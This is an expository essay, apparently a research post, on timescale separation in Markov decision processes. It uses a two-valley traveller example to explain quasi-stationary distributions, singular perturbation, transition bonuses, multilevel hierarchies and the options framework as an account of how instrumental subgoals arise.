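Simon's building has cubicles, rooms and a slow drift towards a common temperature, but the heat has no goal. Ando and Simon's theorem applies to systems that make no choices, which include the traveller once she has resolved always to work. We found the eigenvalue of 0.99801 without using her wages, and it would be the same if both valleys paid nothing or if she hated valley B.

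If she always headed for the pass, she would have a different matrix and a different smaller chain, and the theorem would apply equally well. The theorem shows that a single probability of leaving can represent her whole settled pattern of life in one valley. But only her wages give her a reason to prefer one such probability to another, so to say how she should behave, we would have to carry out the same perturbation for a system with actions and rewards.

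## How settled fast behaviour becomes a choice at the slower level

A traveller who always heads for the pass has no stationary distribution in valley A, because she eventually crosses to B. The settled pattern that Kosoy proposed to treat as an action is therefore a quasi-stationary distribution, which describes only travellers who have not yet left A.

To calculate it, we keep only the part of the traveller's transition matrix that covers moves inside the valley. Under "head for the pass", the rows of this restricted matrix, P_A, are (0.55, 0.45) for the field and (0.0495, 0.9405) for the pass. The row for the pass adds up to 0.99 because the traveller has a 0.01 chance of crossing.

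Let τ be the step on which she leaves. Collet, Martínez and San Martín (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions*, define such a distribution, q, by what happens to a traveller whose starting place is random with probabilities q. For every number of steps *t*,

Pr( she is at *s* after *t* steps | τ > *t* ) = q(*s*)

Applying this to a single step gives an equation for q:

Σ q(*s*) P_A(*s*, *s′*) = λ q(*s′*), with the sum running over all *s* in the valley

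Here λ is the probability that she is still in the valley one step later. In matrix terms, q is a left eigenvector of P_A with eigenvalue λ. If she can get from any place in the valley to any other without leaving, exactly one left eigenvector is a probability distribution, and its eigenvalue is the largest. Darroch and Seneta worked out this theory for finite chains in 1965.

For the traveller who heads for the pass, λ is about 0.991 and q is about (0.101, 0.899). If we closed the valley so that nobody could leave, her stationary distribution would be (0.1, 0.9). Travellers leave the open valley only from the pass, so those who remain are slightly more likely to be in the field.

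A newcomer to the valley arrives in the field. If she is still in the valley, her chance of being at the pass is 0.45 after one step, 0.87 after five and 0.898 after ten. *Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity* (2019) proves that these conditional probabilities approach q from any starting place, under the same conditions as for an ordinary stationary distribution.

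### When she leaves and where she goes

The slow level needs two facts about a settled traveller. One is that her leaving time is geometric, like the number of throws of a die until the first six. After one step she is still in the valley with probability λ, and if she is, her probabilities are again q. The next step therefore multiplies the chance by λ once more, and so on:

Pr( τ > *t* ) = λᵗ

The exit rate is 1 − λ, or about 0.009, and the mean stay is 1/(1 − λ), or about 111 steps. Half of such travellers leave within 77 steps. A traveller who has already been in the valley for 500 steps can expect to stay another 111, the same as one who has just settled.

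The other fact is that where she goes is independent of when she leaves. Martínez (2019), in *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains*, gives a short proof. To leave for a destination *e* from place *s* on step *n*, she has to stay in the valley for *n* − 1 steps, be at *s* by then, and move from *s* to *e*:

Pr( τ = *n*, from *s* to *e* ) = λⁿ⁻¹ · q(*s*) · P(*s*, *e*)

The first factor depends only on the time, and the other two depend only on the places. Her chance of ending up at *e*, whenever she leaves, is the sum of q(*s*)P(*s*, *e*) over all *s*, divided by 1 − λ.

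Valley A has only one way out, so we need a second to show this. Suppose that a ferry at the field carries the traveller to a third valley, C, with a chance of 0.01 per step, just as the pass takes her to B. Her chance of leaving is then 0.01 per step wherever she is, and q is exactly (0.1, 0.9). If she is settled and heads for the pass, nine in ten departures lead to B, whether they come on the first step or the four hundredth. If she works, nine in ten lead to C. Her routine affects where she is likely to go next but not how soon she leaves. For a newcomer in the field, destination and timing are not independent, because if she leaves on her first step, she can only have taken the ferry.

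*Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) states the same two facts for systems that move continuously, where the geometric distribution becomes an exponential one.

### What the slow level can forget

Suppose an observer records only which valley the traveller is in. Once she has settled, he needs to know only her valley and her routine to forecast her next departure. Knowing how long she has been there or which way she came wouldn't improve the forecast. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state must likewise depend only on the current state and action, so "valley A" can serve as a state at the slow level and the routine as an action.

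This is exact only if she is settled from the start. A newcomer starts in the field and can't cross on her first step, so the record of valleys has a slight memory. According to *Near-Optimal Mean-Variance Controls under Two-time-scale Formulations and Applications* (2014), a process that records only the group is generally not a Markov chain, but it converges to one as ε shrinks. In our example, a newcomer who heads for the pass stays 113.2 steps on average, compared with 111.2 for a settled traveller. If crossings were ten times rarer, the average stay would be more than 1,100 steps, but the newcomer's delay would still be about two steps.

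### The range of settled behaviour

The traveller can also mix her two actions, or work in one place and head for the pass in the other. To describe everything she could settle into, we close the valley again and let x(*s*, *a*) be the share of all steps, over a very long run, that she spends at place *s* taking action *a*. These numbers can't be negative, they add up to 1, and they have to balance:

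Σ x(*s′*, *a*) = Σ x(*s*, *a*) P\*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The left side sums over actions to give the share of steps she spends at *s′*. The right side sums over all places and actions to give the share of steps on which she arrives at *s′* or stays there. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove that every policy leads to frequencies that satisfy these conditions, and that every solution is produced by some policy that depends only on the present state.

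Because the conditions are linear, the solutions form a polytope. Its corners are the policies that never randomise, and neighbouring corners differ in what the traveller does at a single place. In valley A there are four of them, and the polytope is a flat, four-sided figure:

| Action in the field | Action at the pass | Share of time at the pass, valley closed | The same, valley open and not yet left | Mean stay once settled, in steps |
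|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 0.1 | 0.099 | 1,009 |
| Work | Head for the pass | 0.5 | 0.477 | 209 |
| Head for the pass | Work | 0.5 | 0.4997 | 200 |
| Head for the pass | Head for the pass | 0.9 | 0.899 | 111 |

The average reward is the sum of x(*s*, *a*) times the reward for taking *a* at *s*. When ε is small, the exit rate is close to the sum of x(*s*, *a*) times the chance of leaving from *s* under *a*. Both sums are linear in x, so a point halfway between two corners has an average reward and an exit rate halfway between those of the corners.

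In valley A, both sums depend only on *p*, the share of her time she spends at the pass, so for the slow level the four-sided figure shrinks to a line segment from 0.1 to 0.9. She earns 1 − *p* in wages per step and leaves at a rate of 0.01*p*. At the slow level, *p* can be treated as the action, and choosing it means weighing the lost wages against the advantage of reaching valley B sooner.

Each value of *p* in the range corresponds to something she can do. Suppose she wants to spend 0.3 of her time at the pass, halfway between the first two rows of the table. She works whenever she is in the field. At the pass, under Luo and Pappas's formula, she works with probability 1/6 and heads for the pass with probability 5/6. A fair coin would not give 0.3, because she tosses it only at the pass, and the two policies put her there for different fractions of the time, 0.1 and 0.5.

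The segment would not be enough if crossing required effort. Suppose she could cross only by heading for the pass while already standing at it. The two middle rows would still put her at the pass half the time, but one would have an exit rate of about 0.005 and the other would never get her out. The full polytope distinguishes them because it records what she does in each place as well as how often she is there.

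The polytope also describes a large valley compactly. A valley with thirty places and two actions has more than a billion policies that never randomise, but the linear conditions involve only sixty numbers, and a standard linear program can find the best combination of wages and departures. Policies that depend on the past add nothing new in the long run. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* shows that under any policy, the chance that the observed frequencies lie more than a given distance from the polytope falls exponentially with time.

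All of this holds exactly only for a closed valley. When the valley is open, λ depends on q, and Collet and colleagues point out that this makes the equation for q nonlinear. The attainable quasi-stationary distributions then need not form an exact polytope. In the table, opening the valley hardly changes the shares for three of the four policies, but the share for "work in the field, head for the pass at the pass" drops from 0.5 to 0.477. Under that policy the traveller tends to linger wherever she is, so she takes longer to settle and the approximation is worse.

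### Settling before leaving

A quasi-stationary distribution can exist but be useless as a description if the process usually ends before settling into it. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, calculated an example in which the size of an animal population fluctuates until a catastrophe wipes it out. The distribution of sizes settled at a rate of 0.098. When catastrophes occurred at a rate of 0.001, the distribution came within 0.05 of its settled form while almost every population was still alive. About 5 per cent of populations lasted that long when the catastrophe rate equalled the settling rate, and fewer than one in three million did when the catastrophe rate was 0.5.

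So settling has to be much faster than leaving under every policy that the slow level might choose. In the valleys, the slowest of the four policies to settle is the one with a share of 0.477. Among travellers still in the valley, a deviation from the settled shares shrinks by about a tenth per step under that policy, and the mean stay is 209 steps, so the condition holds comfortably. It would fail if the traveller had to carry out a year-long plan in a valley that she usually left within a week.

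Internal traps cause another kind of failure. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred falls into a pit in valley A and can't get out, while the rest head for the pass. After 1,000 steps, about 99 per cent of those still in the valley are in the pit. An observer who knows how long someone has been in the valley can forecast much better than one who knows only her valley and her routine, so the slow level is not memoryless.

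Traps also break the correspondence between policies and frequencies. Luo and Pappas assume that under every fixed rule there is a single set of places to which the agent keeps returning. The long-run frequencies then don't depend on where she started, as *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) also states. If there are several places she can't escape from, her frequencies depend on which one she enters. Krass and Vrieze, in *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, note that there may then be no rule based only on the present state that achieves given target frequencies. They construct a policy that changes its rule over time.

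Research on control with weak links has usually ruled out such traps from the start. Abbad, Filar and Bielecki, in *Algorithms for singularly perturbed limiting average Markov control problems*, assume that without the weak links the system would consist of separate processes, each able to reach all of its own states. Places that the traveller passes through and never revisits are less of a problem, and *Ergodic Control of a Singularly Perturbed Markov Process in Discrete Time* extends the theory to allow for them. If people do eventually climb out of the pit, we can repair the description by making the pit a metastate with its own branch on the tree.

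Some slow behaviour does not correspond to any branch of Kosoy's tree. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) notes that studying exits in this way is useful only when the long-lasting condition corresponds to a confined region of the state space. The tree meets this requirement by definition, because each metastate is a set of leaves, but the slow features of a real environment may not correspond to such sets.

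### When the agent changes the timescales

In the original valleys, no action gives the traveller more than a 0.01 chance of crossing in one step, and whatever she does, she has at least about a 0.05 chance of moving between the field and the pass. The environment therefore keeps the two speeds separate however she behaves. In other environments, the separation can depend on the agent's behaviour.

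Suppose a new train takes a traveller at the pass across with probability 0.5 per step. If she heads for the pass from the field and then takes the train, valley A still has a quasi-stationary distribution, (0.25, 0.75), with a mean stay of about 2.7 steps. But a newcomer stays about 4.3 steps on average, because she spends most of her visit getting to the station. She leaves before her behaviour settles, so the quasi-stationary distribution describes her visit poorly. If she then works in B, that valley remains a metastate, but A is now only a place she passes through.

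This is a difficulty for the proposal as a general account of instrumental goals. Going to the pass is just as instrumental with the railway as without it, and an observer would have even more reason to describe her as trying to get there. Yet under this policy there is no settled pattern in A that could be an option at the slow level. Timescale separation can at most explain subgoals whose benefits take much longer to arrive than it takes to settle into pursuing them.

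An agent can also create a separation that the world doesn't impose. If someone lives in two rooms joined by an open door, but walks through it only once in a thousand steps, each room becomes a metastate. We would find a gap in the eigenvalues if we recorded her movements, although nothing about the house is slow. If she stays in one room because she is trying to finish a book there, her goal explains the separation, and using the separation to explain her goal would be circular. To avoid this, we would have to look at what every available action does, including the ones she never takes.

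Reliable control makes this harder. If the traveller could stand still for as long as she liked, the policy "stay where you are" would turn the field and the pass into two traps. But the slow level doesn't have to use that policy. For each long-run pattern it might select, it only needs some policy that comes close to that pattern and settles quickly. *Fast convergence to state-action frequency polytopes for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives the same bounds on convergence speed for every target in the polytope, using policies without multiple traps.

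Fast behaviour can also settle without coming to rest. *Averaging and linear programming in some singularly perturbed problems of optimal control* (Gaitsgory and Rossomakhine, 2013) gives an example with two fast variables that each move towards the value of a control, and a slow variable that starts at 2 and incurs a larger penalty the further it is from zero. If we assume that the fast variables have reached the values of their controls, the slow variable can't move, and the lowest possible total penalty is 40. But cycling the two controls quickly keeps the fast variables lagging behind, and the lag moves the slow variable to zero. This reduces the total penalty to about 10.3, and a better choice of controls reduces it to about 8.5. The fast variables never stop moving, but the long-run frequencies with which they and the controls take each combination of values do settle.

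Gaitsgory and Rossomakhine therefore replace the fast part with these joint frequencies, which play "the role of controls" in an averaged version of the slow system. Under suitable conditions, as the gap between the speeds grows, every way of controlling the full system has a matching choice of frequencies, and every choice of frequencies can be carried out in the full system. One condition is that the fast part can reach the same frequencies wherever it starts, which again rules out internal traps. This result is close to what Kosoy suggested for decision processes, and it comes with a proof, but it covers only continuous motion without randomness and a single pair of levels. In a tree with twenty levels, the conditions would have to hold at every fork.

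## How the slow level sets rewards for the fast level

In valley A, the traveller gives up a wage of 1 for each step she spends at the pass instead of in the field, and each of those steps gives her a 0.01 chance of moving to valley B. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the move, which we can calculate with singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems that combine fast and slow changes.

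### A small number in front of a derivative

The theory usually starts from two differential equations, one for a slow variable *y* and one for a fast variable *z*:

d*y*/dt = F(*y*, *z*)

ε · d*z*/dt = G(*y*, *z*)

Dividing the second equation by ε gives *z* a rate of change of G/ε, which is very large unless G is close to zero. So *z* quickly runs to a value at which G is zero, its equilibrium for the current value of *y*. As *y* changes, the equilibrium shifts and *z* follows it. If we write the equilibrium as *z* = φ(*y*), the system soon moves along this curve, and one equation is enough to describe it:

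d*y*/dt = F(*y*, φ(*y*))

Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1952 that this shortcut becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero, provided that the equilibrium is stable and separate from any others and that *z* starts close enough to be drawn to it. Over any fixed period, the true *y* then approaches the solution of the shorter equation, and *z* approaches φ(*y*) at all times after the initial rush. Kokotović, Khalil and O'Reilly developed the theory for engineers in their textbook *Singular Perturbation Methods in Control* (1986). If the equilibrium is stable in a somewhat stronger sense, the error is of order ε.

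For example, suppose that a thousand travellers start in the field of valley A, always head for the pass and never return once they have crossed. Let *n* be the number still in the valley and *m* the number at the pass. If we measure time in units of 1/ε steps, so that one unit is 100 steps, the average numbers approximately follow

d*n*/dt = −*m*

ε · d*m*/dt = 0.45*n* − 0.5*m*

The fast variable *m* soon reaches 0.9*n*, and the slow equation becomes d*n*/dt = −0.9*n*. This gives 407 travellers remaining in the valley after 100 steps, compared with 413 from a step-by-step calculation. If crossings were ten times rarer and we waited ten times as long, the two results would differ by about 0.6 of a traveller instead of 6.

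If we set ε = 0 in the second equation, it is no longer a differential equation, and it fixes *m* at 0.9*n* from the start. That would put 900 travellers at the pass when all of them are in the field. The perturbation is called "singular" because the equations with ε = 0 are of a different kind from those with a tiny ε.

In decision processes, an agent can keep the fast variable from settling at an equilibrium, as in the example from Gaitsgory and Rossomakhine, so the analysis instead uses the long-run share of time the variable spends in each state.

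### Rare crossings are not the same as none

Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, illustrate the difference with an example from Schweitzer. A system has two states and switches between them with probability ε/2 at each step. For every positive ε, however small, it spends half its time in each state in the long run, but when ε is zero, it stays in its starting state forever.

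The traveller's best plan has the same kind of jump. If both passes are closed and she is in A, her best option is to work, which earns 0.9 per step. If the passes are even slightly open, her best plan earns about 2.44 per step in the long run, wherever she starts. If she rounded the crossing probability down to zero when planning, she would work in both valleys and earn only 1.8.

Ignoring slow changes also leads to worse plans in more realistic problems. Wang and Jiang (2024), in *Faster Approximate Dynamic Programming by Freezing Slow States*, tested planning methods on service queues, an electricity market and the allocation of interventions in a changing environment. A method that ignored the slow part of the state gave particularly poor results.

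In 1981, Quadrat and Delebecque (*Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions*) and Phillips and Kokotović were among the first to study singular perturbation with choices. According to Abbad and El bahja's *Policy Improvement Algorithm for Singularly Perturbed Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, the two pairs arrived at the same equation for the best plan. Phillips and Kokotović changed the unit of time to 1/ε steps, as we did for the thousand travellers. In these units, crossings happen at a moderate rate and everything inside a valley happens very fast.

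Later researchers studied when a single limit problem can replace a family of problems, one for each small ε. In the limit problem, a policy's score is the limit of its average reward as ε shrinks towards zero. The limit control principle is that a policy optimal for this problem is nearly optimal for the real one. For any margin we choose, its average reward is within that margin of the best possible if ε is small enough. *Singularly perturbed Markov control problem* (Bielecki and Filar, 1991) proved this for average rewards.

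The usual conditions require finitely many states and actions. When ε is zero, the groups must be completely separate, and under every policy the agent must be able to get from any state in its group to any other state in that group. When ε is positive, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The two valleys meet all of these conditions.

We can see why the principle holds by comparing policies directly. The traveller has sixteen policies that never randomise, and the average reward of each is one polynomial in ε divided by another. If she heads for the pass in A and works in B, it is

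(244 + 316ε) / (100 + 118ε)

and if she always works, it is

(18 + 22ε) / (10 + 11ε)

Two different ratios of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of ε. So below some value of ε, the ranking of the sixteen policies never changes, and the same policy is always best. Abbad and El bahja use this argument for discounted rewards. *Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar, 1999) gives algorithms that find such a policy even when the groups contain traps or places the agent never revisits.

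The principle gives no threshold for how small ε has to be. In Abbad and El bahja's results, the error in a policy's value is of order ε, but its size for a particular ε depends on the problem.

### Deriving the transition bonus

For a problem with average rewards, the best plan satisfies an optimality equation at every state:

*g* + *h*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s′*) ]

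Here *g* is the average reward, and *h*(*s*) is the relative value of a state, meaning how much more total reward an agent can expect from starting there than from some reference state. Under the best action, the reward for a step plus the relative value of the next state equals the average reward plus the relative value of the current state.

Being in the better valley is an advantage that lasts until the traveller next crosses, which takes something like 1/ε steps. The difference in relative value between valleys therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε. Being in a better place within a valley is an advantage only for the few steps she takes to settle. So for a place *s* in metastate *i* we can write

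*h*(*s*) = V(*i*) + *w*(*s*)

where V(*i*) is the slow value, shared by the whole metastate, and *w*(*s*) is a much smaller correction for the exact place.

If we put this into the optimality equation, the slow value cancels for every move inside the metastate, because V(*i*) then appears on both sides. It matters only when she crosses. Let c(*j* | *s*, *a*) be the chance of crossing to metastate *j*. The equation becomes

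*g* + *w*(*s*) ≈ max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ c(*j* | *s*, *a*) (V(*j*) − V(*i*)) + Σ P\*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *w*(*s′*) ]

The first sum runs over the other metastates and the second over the places in *i*. As before, P\* stands for the movements when nobody can cross. The terms we left out are crossing probabilities multiplied by the small corrections *w*, so they are of order ε. The first sum stays about the same size however rare the crossings are, because the crossing probability is proportional to ε and the slow values differ by an amount proportional to 1/ε.

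This is the optimality equation of a closed valley with a changed reward. To first order, the best fast policy in metastate *i* is the one that would maximise the long-run average of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ c(*j* | *s*, *a*) (V(*j*) − V(*i*))

if the agent could never leave. The second term is the transition bonus. For each possible crossing, it is the probability of the crossing times the difference in slow value. Abbad and El bahja derive the same modified reward for discounted problems, and algorithms such as the one by Abbad and colleagues use it by going back and forth between improving behaviour inside each group and recalculating the slow values.

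We still need the slow values themselves. Averaging the equation over the settled shares *x* removes *w* and leaves one equation for each metastate:

*g* = max over *x* of [ *r̄*(*x*) + Σ *e*(*j* | *x*) (V(*j*) − V(*i*)) ]

where *r̄*(*x*) is the average reward of that settled behaviour and *e*(*j* | *x*) is its exit rate to metastate *j*. These are the optimality equations of a smaller MDP, with metastates as its states and settled behaviours as its actions. For two levels and under the conditions above, Kosoy's central claim is therefore a theorem with a known order of error.

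The transition bonus is also a natural candidate for the "instrumental value" that Kosoy left undefined in 2023, because it is the part of the reward for being somewhere that comes entirely from what being there may lead to. Kosoy hasn't equated the two herself.

### The best plan for the two valleys

Let *p* be the share of time that the traveller spends at the pass, which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and let D be V(B) − V(A). The two equations are

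In A: *g* = max over *p* of [ (1 − *p*) + 0.01*p*D ]

In B: *g* = max over *p* of [ 3(1 − *p*) − 0.01*p*D ]

In A, a step at the pass costs a wage of 1 and brings 0.01D. She should spend as much time there as she can if D is more than 100, and as little as she can if it is less. In B, a positive D is a further reason to stay away from the pass. If we assume that D is more than 100, the best shares are 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and the equations become

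*g* = 0.1 + 0.009D = 2.7 − 0.001D

The solution is D = 260 and *g* = 2.44, which agrees with the assumption. The best plan is to head for the pass in A and work in B.

| | Field A | Pass A | Field B | Pass B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage per step | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transition bonus | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Total | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | −2.6 |

The figure of 260 is approximately the total reward she loses by being in A instead of B. A stay in A lasts about 111 steps, during which she earns only 0.1 per step, or 2.34 less than her long-run average. The approximation is good here, since the exact average reward is 2.443 and the plan is exactly optimal when ε is 0.01.

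D depends on the traveller's plan as well as on the valleys. If she always worked, her stays in A would last 1,000 steps and D would be 900, giving a bonus of 9 at the pass. This is more than enough to make her change her plan. She then leaves A sooner, so being there matters less and D falls to 260. The bonus is still larger than the wage in the field, so she has no reason to change again.

We can also derive 260 from a constraint on how travellers move. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) studies optimisation problems with linear constraints that contain a small parameter. Setting the parameter to zero can allow solutions that are impossible for any positive value, so the paper's limit problem keeps an additional constraint. In the valleys, if the passes were closed, we could put all the travellers in B and leave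 them there, but with the passes open, as many must cross from A to B as from B to A in the long run, however rarely anyone crosses. D is the rate at which the average reward would rise if we relaxed this constraint. For example, if a helicopter carried an extra one in a million of all travellers from A to B at each step, the average reward would rise by 260 millionths.

Now suppose that a step in the field of B pays *b* instead of 3. If *b* is 1, the valleys are equally good, D is zero and there is no bonus. The pass is still the way to B, but reaching it is no longer an instrumental goal. If *b* is higher and she always works, D is 450(*b* − 1) and the bonus at the pass of A is 4.5(*b* − 1). It exceeds the wage of 1 only when

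*b* > 11/9, or about 1.22

At *b* = 1.1 the bonus is only 0.45, so she keeps working in A, even though she would be better off in B. In Gallow's terms, the transition bonus measures how useful the pass is to her, and comparing it with the field determines whether pursuing the pass is rational.

The threshold of 11/9 (about 1.2222) is the limit as ε approaches zero. When ε is 0.01, the exact threshold is slightly lower, at 1.2195. If *b* is 1.221, between the two thresholds, the solution to the limit problem wrongly has her work when she should head for the pass, but she loses only about 0.0005 per step.

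### Patience

ε does not appear in the threshold. If crossings were ten times rarer, D would be ten times larger and the bonus would be the same. But this is true only because the traveller doesn't discount later rewards.

Suppose that she does, at a rate ρ per step, so that γ = 1/(1 + ρ). If she always works, the difference between the slow values is approximately

D = 1.8 / (ρ + 0.2ε)

with the original wages. Heading for the pass is worthwhile only if εD is more than 1, which requires ρ to be less than 1.6ε. With ε at 0.01, she will go to the pass if she discounts by less than about 1.6 per cent per step. If crossings were ten times rarer, the limit would be 0.16 per cent.

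So the order in which the two small numbers shrink matters. If we hold the discount rate fixed and let ε go to zero, the bonus disappears and she can ignore the other valley. In 2016, Avrachenkov, Filar, Gaitsgory and Stillman showed that moving from discounted to average rewards is itself a singular perturbation, as Altman had conjectured ten years earlier. To keep the slow level relevant, Abbad and El bahja follow Quadrat and Delebecque in making the discount rate shrink in proportion to ε. Their error bound applies under this scaling.

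This limits what timescale separation can explain. A wider gap between the speeds makes the two-level description more accurate, but it also makes the slow level matter less to an agent with a fixed discount rate. If the gap were large enough, the description would be accurate but the agent would have no reason to act on the slow level.

### More than two levels

Kosoy's tree can have many levels, so the bonus has to work across more than one. *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Abbad and Filar, 1991) treats a system with three speeds. Moves within the smallest groups are fast, moves between some of these groups have probabilities proportional to ε, and the moves that connect everything have probabilities proportional to ε². The paper reduces this to a two-speed problem and solves that. The modified rewards at the bottom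 level then include slow values from both levels above.

Suppose a border road leads from the pass of A to a town in another country. The traveller has a 0.0001 chance per step of taking it, in addition to her chance of crossing to B. In the town, she receives a reward of 10 per step whatever she does, and she has a 0.0001 chance per step of being sent back to the field of A.

Her best plan is now to head for the pass in both valleys, which gives an average reward of about 3.24. At the top level, being in the town is worth about 67,600 more than being in the valleys, so each step at the pass of A gets a border bonus of about 6.76. This makes A the better valley by about 327, even though its field gives a smaller reward. A step at the pass of B therefore gets a bonus of 3.27, which is more than the 3 she would get in the field there.

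So in B she goes to the pass to reach A, and she wants to reach A because of the border. Two differences, one between the countries and one between the valleys, are enough to produce both subgoals, so we didn't have to add either by hand. If she stayed at work whenever she was in B, she would earn about 3.06.

Abbad and Filar's proof covers at most three speeds, but a tree with twenty levels of forks could have twenty. If each level were a hundred times slower than the one below, moves at the root would happen about once in 10³⁸ steps. An agent with any realistic discount rate would ignore most of the tree.

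### What the separation adds

Rewarding a small problem for where it leads doesn't require slow crossings. *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (Bouvrie and Maggioni, 2012) divides an MDP into clusters joined by a few bottleneck states, builds a coarser problem whose states are the bottlenecks, and uses its solution to improve behaviour inside the clusters. One way to choose behaviour for a cluster is to keep the original rewards and add one for reaching a particular state on its boundary. The traveller would get a reward for reaching the pass in this method too, whether crossing took two steps or a hundred.

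The subgoal in our example also survives without any gap between the speeds. Suppose the chance of crossing at each pass were 0.5 per step. The traveller's best plan would stay the same and earn about 2.53. But the pass in B would be a worse place to start than either place in A, because she would probably cross back into A before earning anything. No single number would therefore describe the value of being in valley B.

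When ε is 0.01, the places in B differ by only about 11 in relative value, while the two valleys differ by about 260. A traveller in A can therefore treat B as one place and ignore where in B she will arrive. Timescale separation reduces what she needs to know about the world beyond her valley to one number, though it doesn't create her reason to go to the pass. With fifty valleys, she would need forty-nine differences in value, however many places each valley contained. The derivation takes her rewards as given, so it doesn't show how many final goals would give her the same subgoal.

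### Whether the numbers are goals

The traveller with the bare list can follow the best plan without storing any of these numbers. An observer who knows the wages and the rules of movement can calculate that D is 260, but nothing in the traveller has to correspond to that number. Her goal of reaching the pass is therefore only a description of her behaviour.

Another traveller might keep the number 260 and a map of the crossing chances, and use them to choose each action. If someone changed the number to 90, she would start working at both places in A. So her decision procedure uses the information she carries about the valleys, as the first traveller's uses her note.

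But the 260 represents how much better it is to be in B, not the pass. The pass becomes a subgoal only when the traveller combines the number with her map. If a landslide closed the pass and opened a way to B from the field, she would update her map and stay in the field, while the traveller with a note reading "pass" would still go to the pass. So the traveller with the number explicitly represents a goal at the slow level, as a preference with a strength, but doesn't explicitly represent the subgoal at the fast level.

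This changes if the fast level receives only the totals. A guide might plan the traveller's days in A from a table that lists 1 for the field and 2.6 for the pass. He can't tell that the 2.6 isn't a wage, so reaching the pass is a final goal for him, though it is instrumental for the traveller. If the field in B stopped paying and nobody revised his table, he would keep sending her to the pass, much as she would keep going there if she followed an outdated note.

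Kosoy's claim that no goal has to be written down is therefore correct about the environment and the finished policy. It is less clearly correct about a planner that works through the hierarchy, because the planner has to store slow values while it plans, and these are not very different from the flags in Byrnes's account. Slow values do make it easier to prove that the planner works, because we can measure an error in one by the reward lost. A flag has to match the objective, and it isn't obvious how to measure that match. In the original valleys, any value of D above 100 gives the same plan in A, so a planner that used 150 instead of 260 would lose nothing, and one that used 90 would lose 0.64 per step.

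## Options and the discovery of subgoals

A traveller who plans at the slow level chooses between whole ways of living in a valley. AI researchers had studied this kind of choice long before Kosoy's proposal, and most of their methods don't require crossings between valleys to be slow. The standard framework comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which uses the term "option" for a course of action that may last many steps.

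An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state the agent reaches. For example, "head for the pass until the valley changes" can start at either place in valley A, has the policy of heading for the pass, and stops with probability 1 in valley B and 0 in valley A. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

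If an agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and follows each one until it ends, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process. This is like an MDP except that an action can take a random number of steps. The probabilities of where and when an action ends depend only on the action and the state in which it started. Sutton and colleagues prove that any set of options on any MDP gives such a process, regardless of how fast the MDP's parts change.

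To plan with an option *o*, the agent needs to know the reward it can expect along the way and where it will end up. If *k* is the random number of steps the option takes, these are

r(*s*, *o*) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_{k−1} ]

p(*s′* | *s*, *o*) = Σ γᵏ Pr( *o* ends at *s′* after *k* steps ), with the sum running over all *k*

Sutton and colleagues call this a multi-time model because it combines all the possible finishing times. If γ is 0.99, a traveller who starts in the field of A and heads for the pass can expect discounted wages of 7.2 on the way, and p is 0.46 for the field of B. She is certain to reach B eventually, so p is less than 1 only because it is discounted for the delay. Ringstrom and Schrater keep the finishing times separate, which would matter to someone who had to be in B by a particular day.

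In their main example, Sutton and colleagues put an agent in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time. They gave it eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. The planning method starts with rough values for the cells and improves them in rounds. When the goal was in a hallway and the agent planned with single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per round. With the hallway options, it had a complete optimal plan after two rounds.

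When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem, because they only led to hallways. With single moves added, the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round. In a separate trial-and-error learning test, options helped the agent reach the goal sooner from the first attempt. But an agent with only hallway options did worse in the long run when the goal was in the middle of a room.

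### Where the subgoal gets its value

Sutton and colleagues chose the hallways as subgoals themselves. They write that they "assume the subgoals are given" and leave open where subgoals come from, but they explain how to learn an option for a given subgoal. The designer assigns each stopping state a subgoal value, and the agent learns the policy that maximises the discounted rewards along the way plus the discounted subgoal value of the state where it stops. For the hallway options, the target hallway had a subgoal value of 1 and the other stopping states had 0.

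That test had no other rewards, so any positive subgoal value would have worked for the target. In the valleys, the size of the value matters. If γ is 0.99, the traveller will learn to head for the pass only if arrival in B has a subgoal value above about 201. If a designer sets it at 150, she will learn to work in A and leave only by accident. Solving the whole problem gives the field of B a value of about 258, so heading for the pass is the right choice. The options framework includes subgoal values but no rule for choosing them, whereas the two-level calculation provides such a rule.

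Deriving such values doesn't require slow crossings, though. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) describes agents that follow an outline written by a programmer. A taxi's outline might be to choose a passenger, fetch her and deliver her, leaving the taxi to learn which passenger and route to choose. Whenever one routine calls another, it passes down a value for each state in which the called routine could finish. The taxi then takes into account where a delivery will leave it.

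Marthi and colleagues tested this in a six-by-six grid with two passengers, which has 15,552 states. A learner that ignored what happened after each routine learned a slightly worse policy than learners that accounted for it, because it too often took generous passengers to remote places. So a parent task can set the value of a subgoal even when everything happens within a few steps, though here the programmer supplied the subgoal of fetching the passenger.

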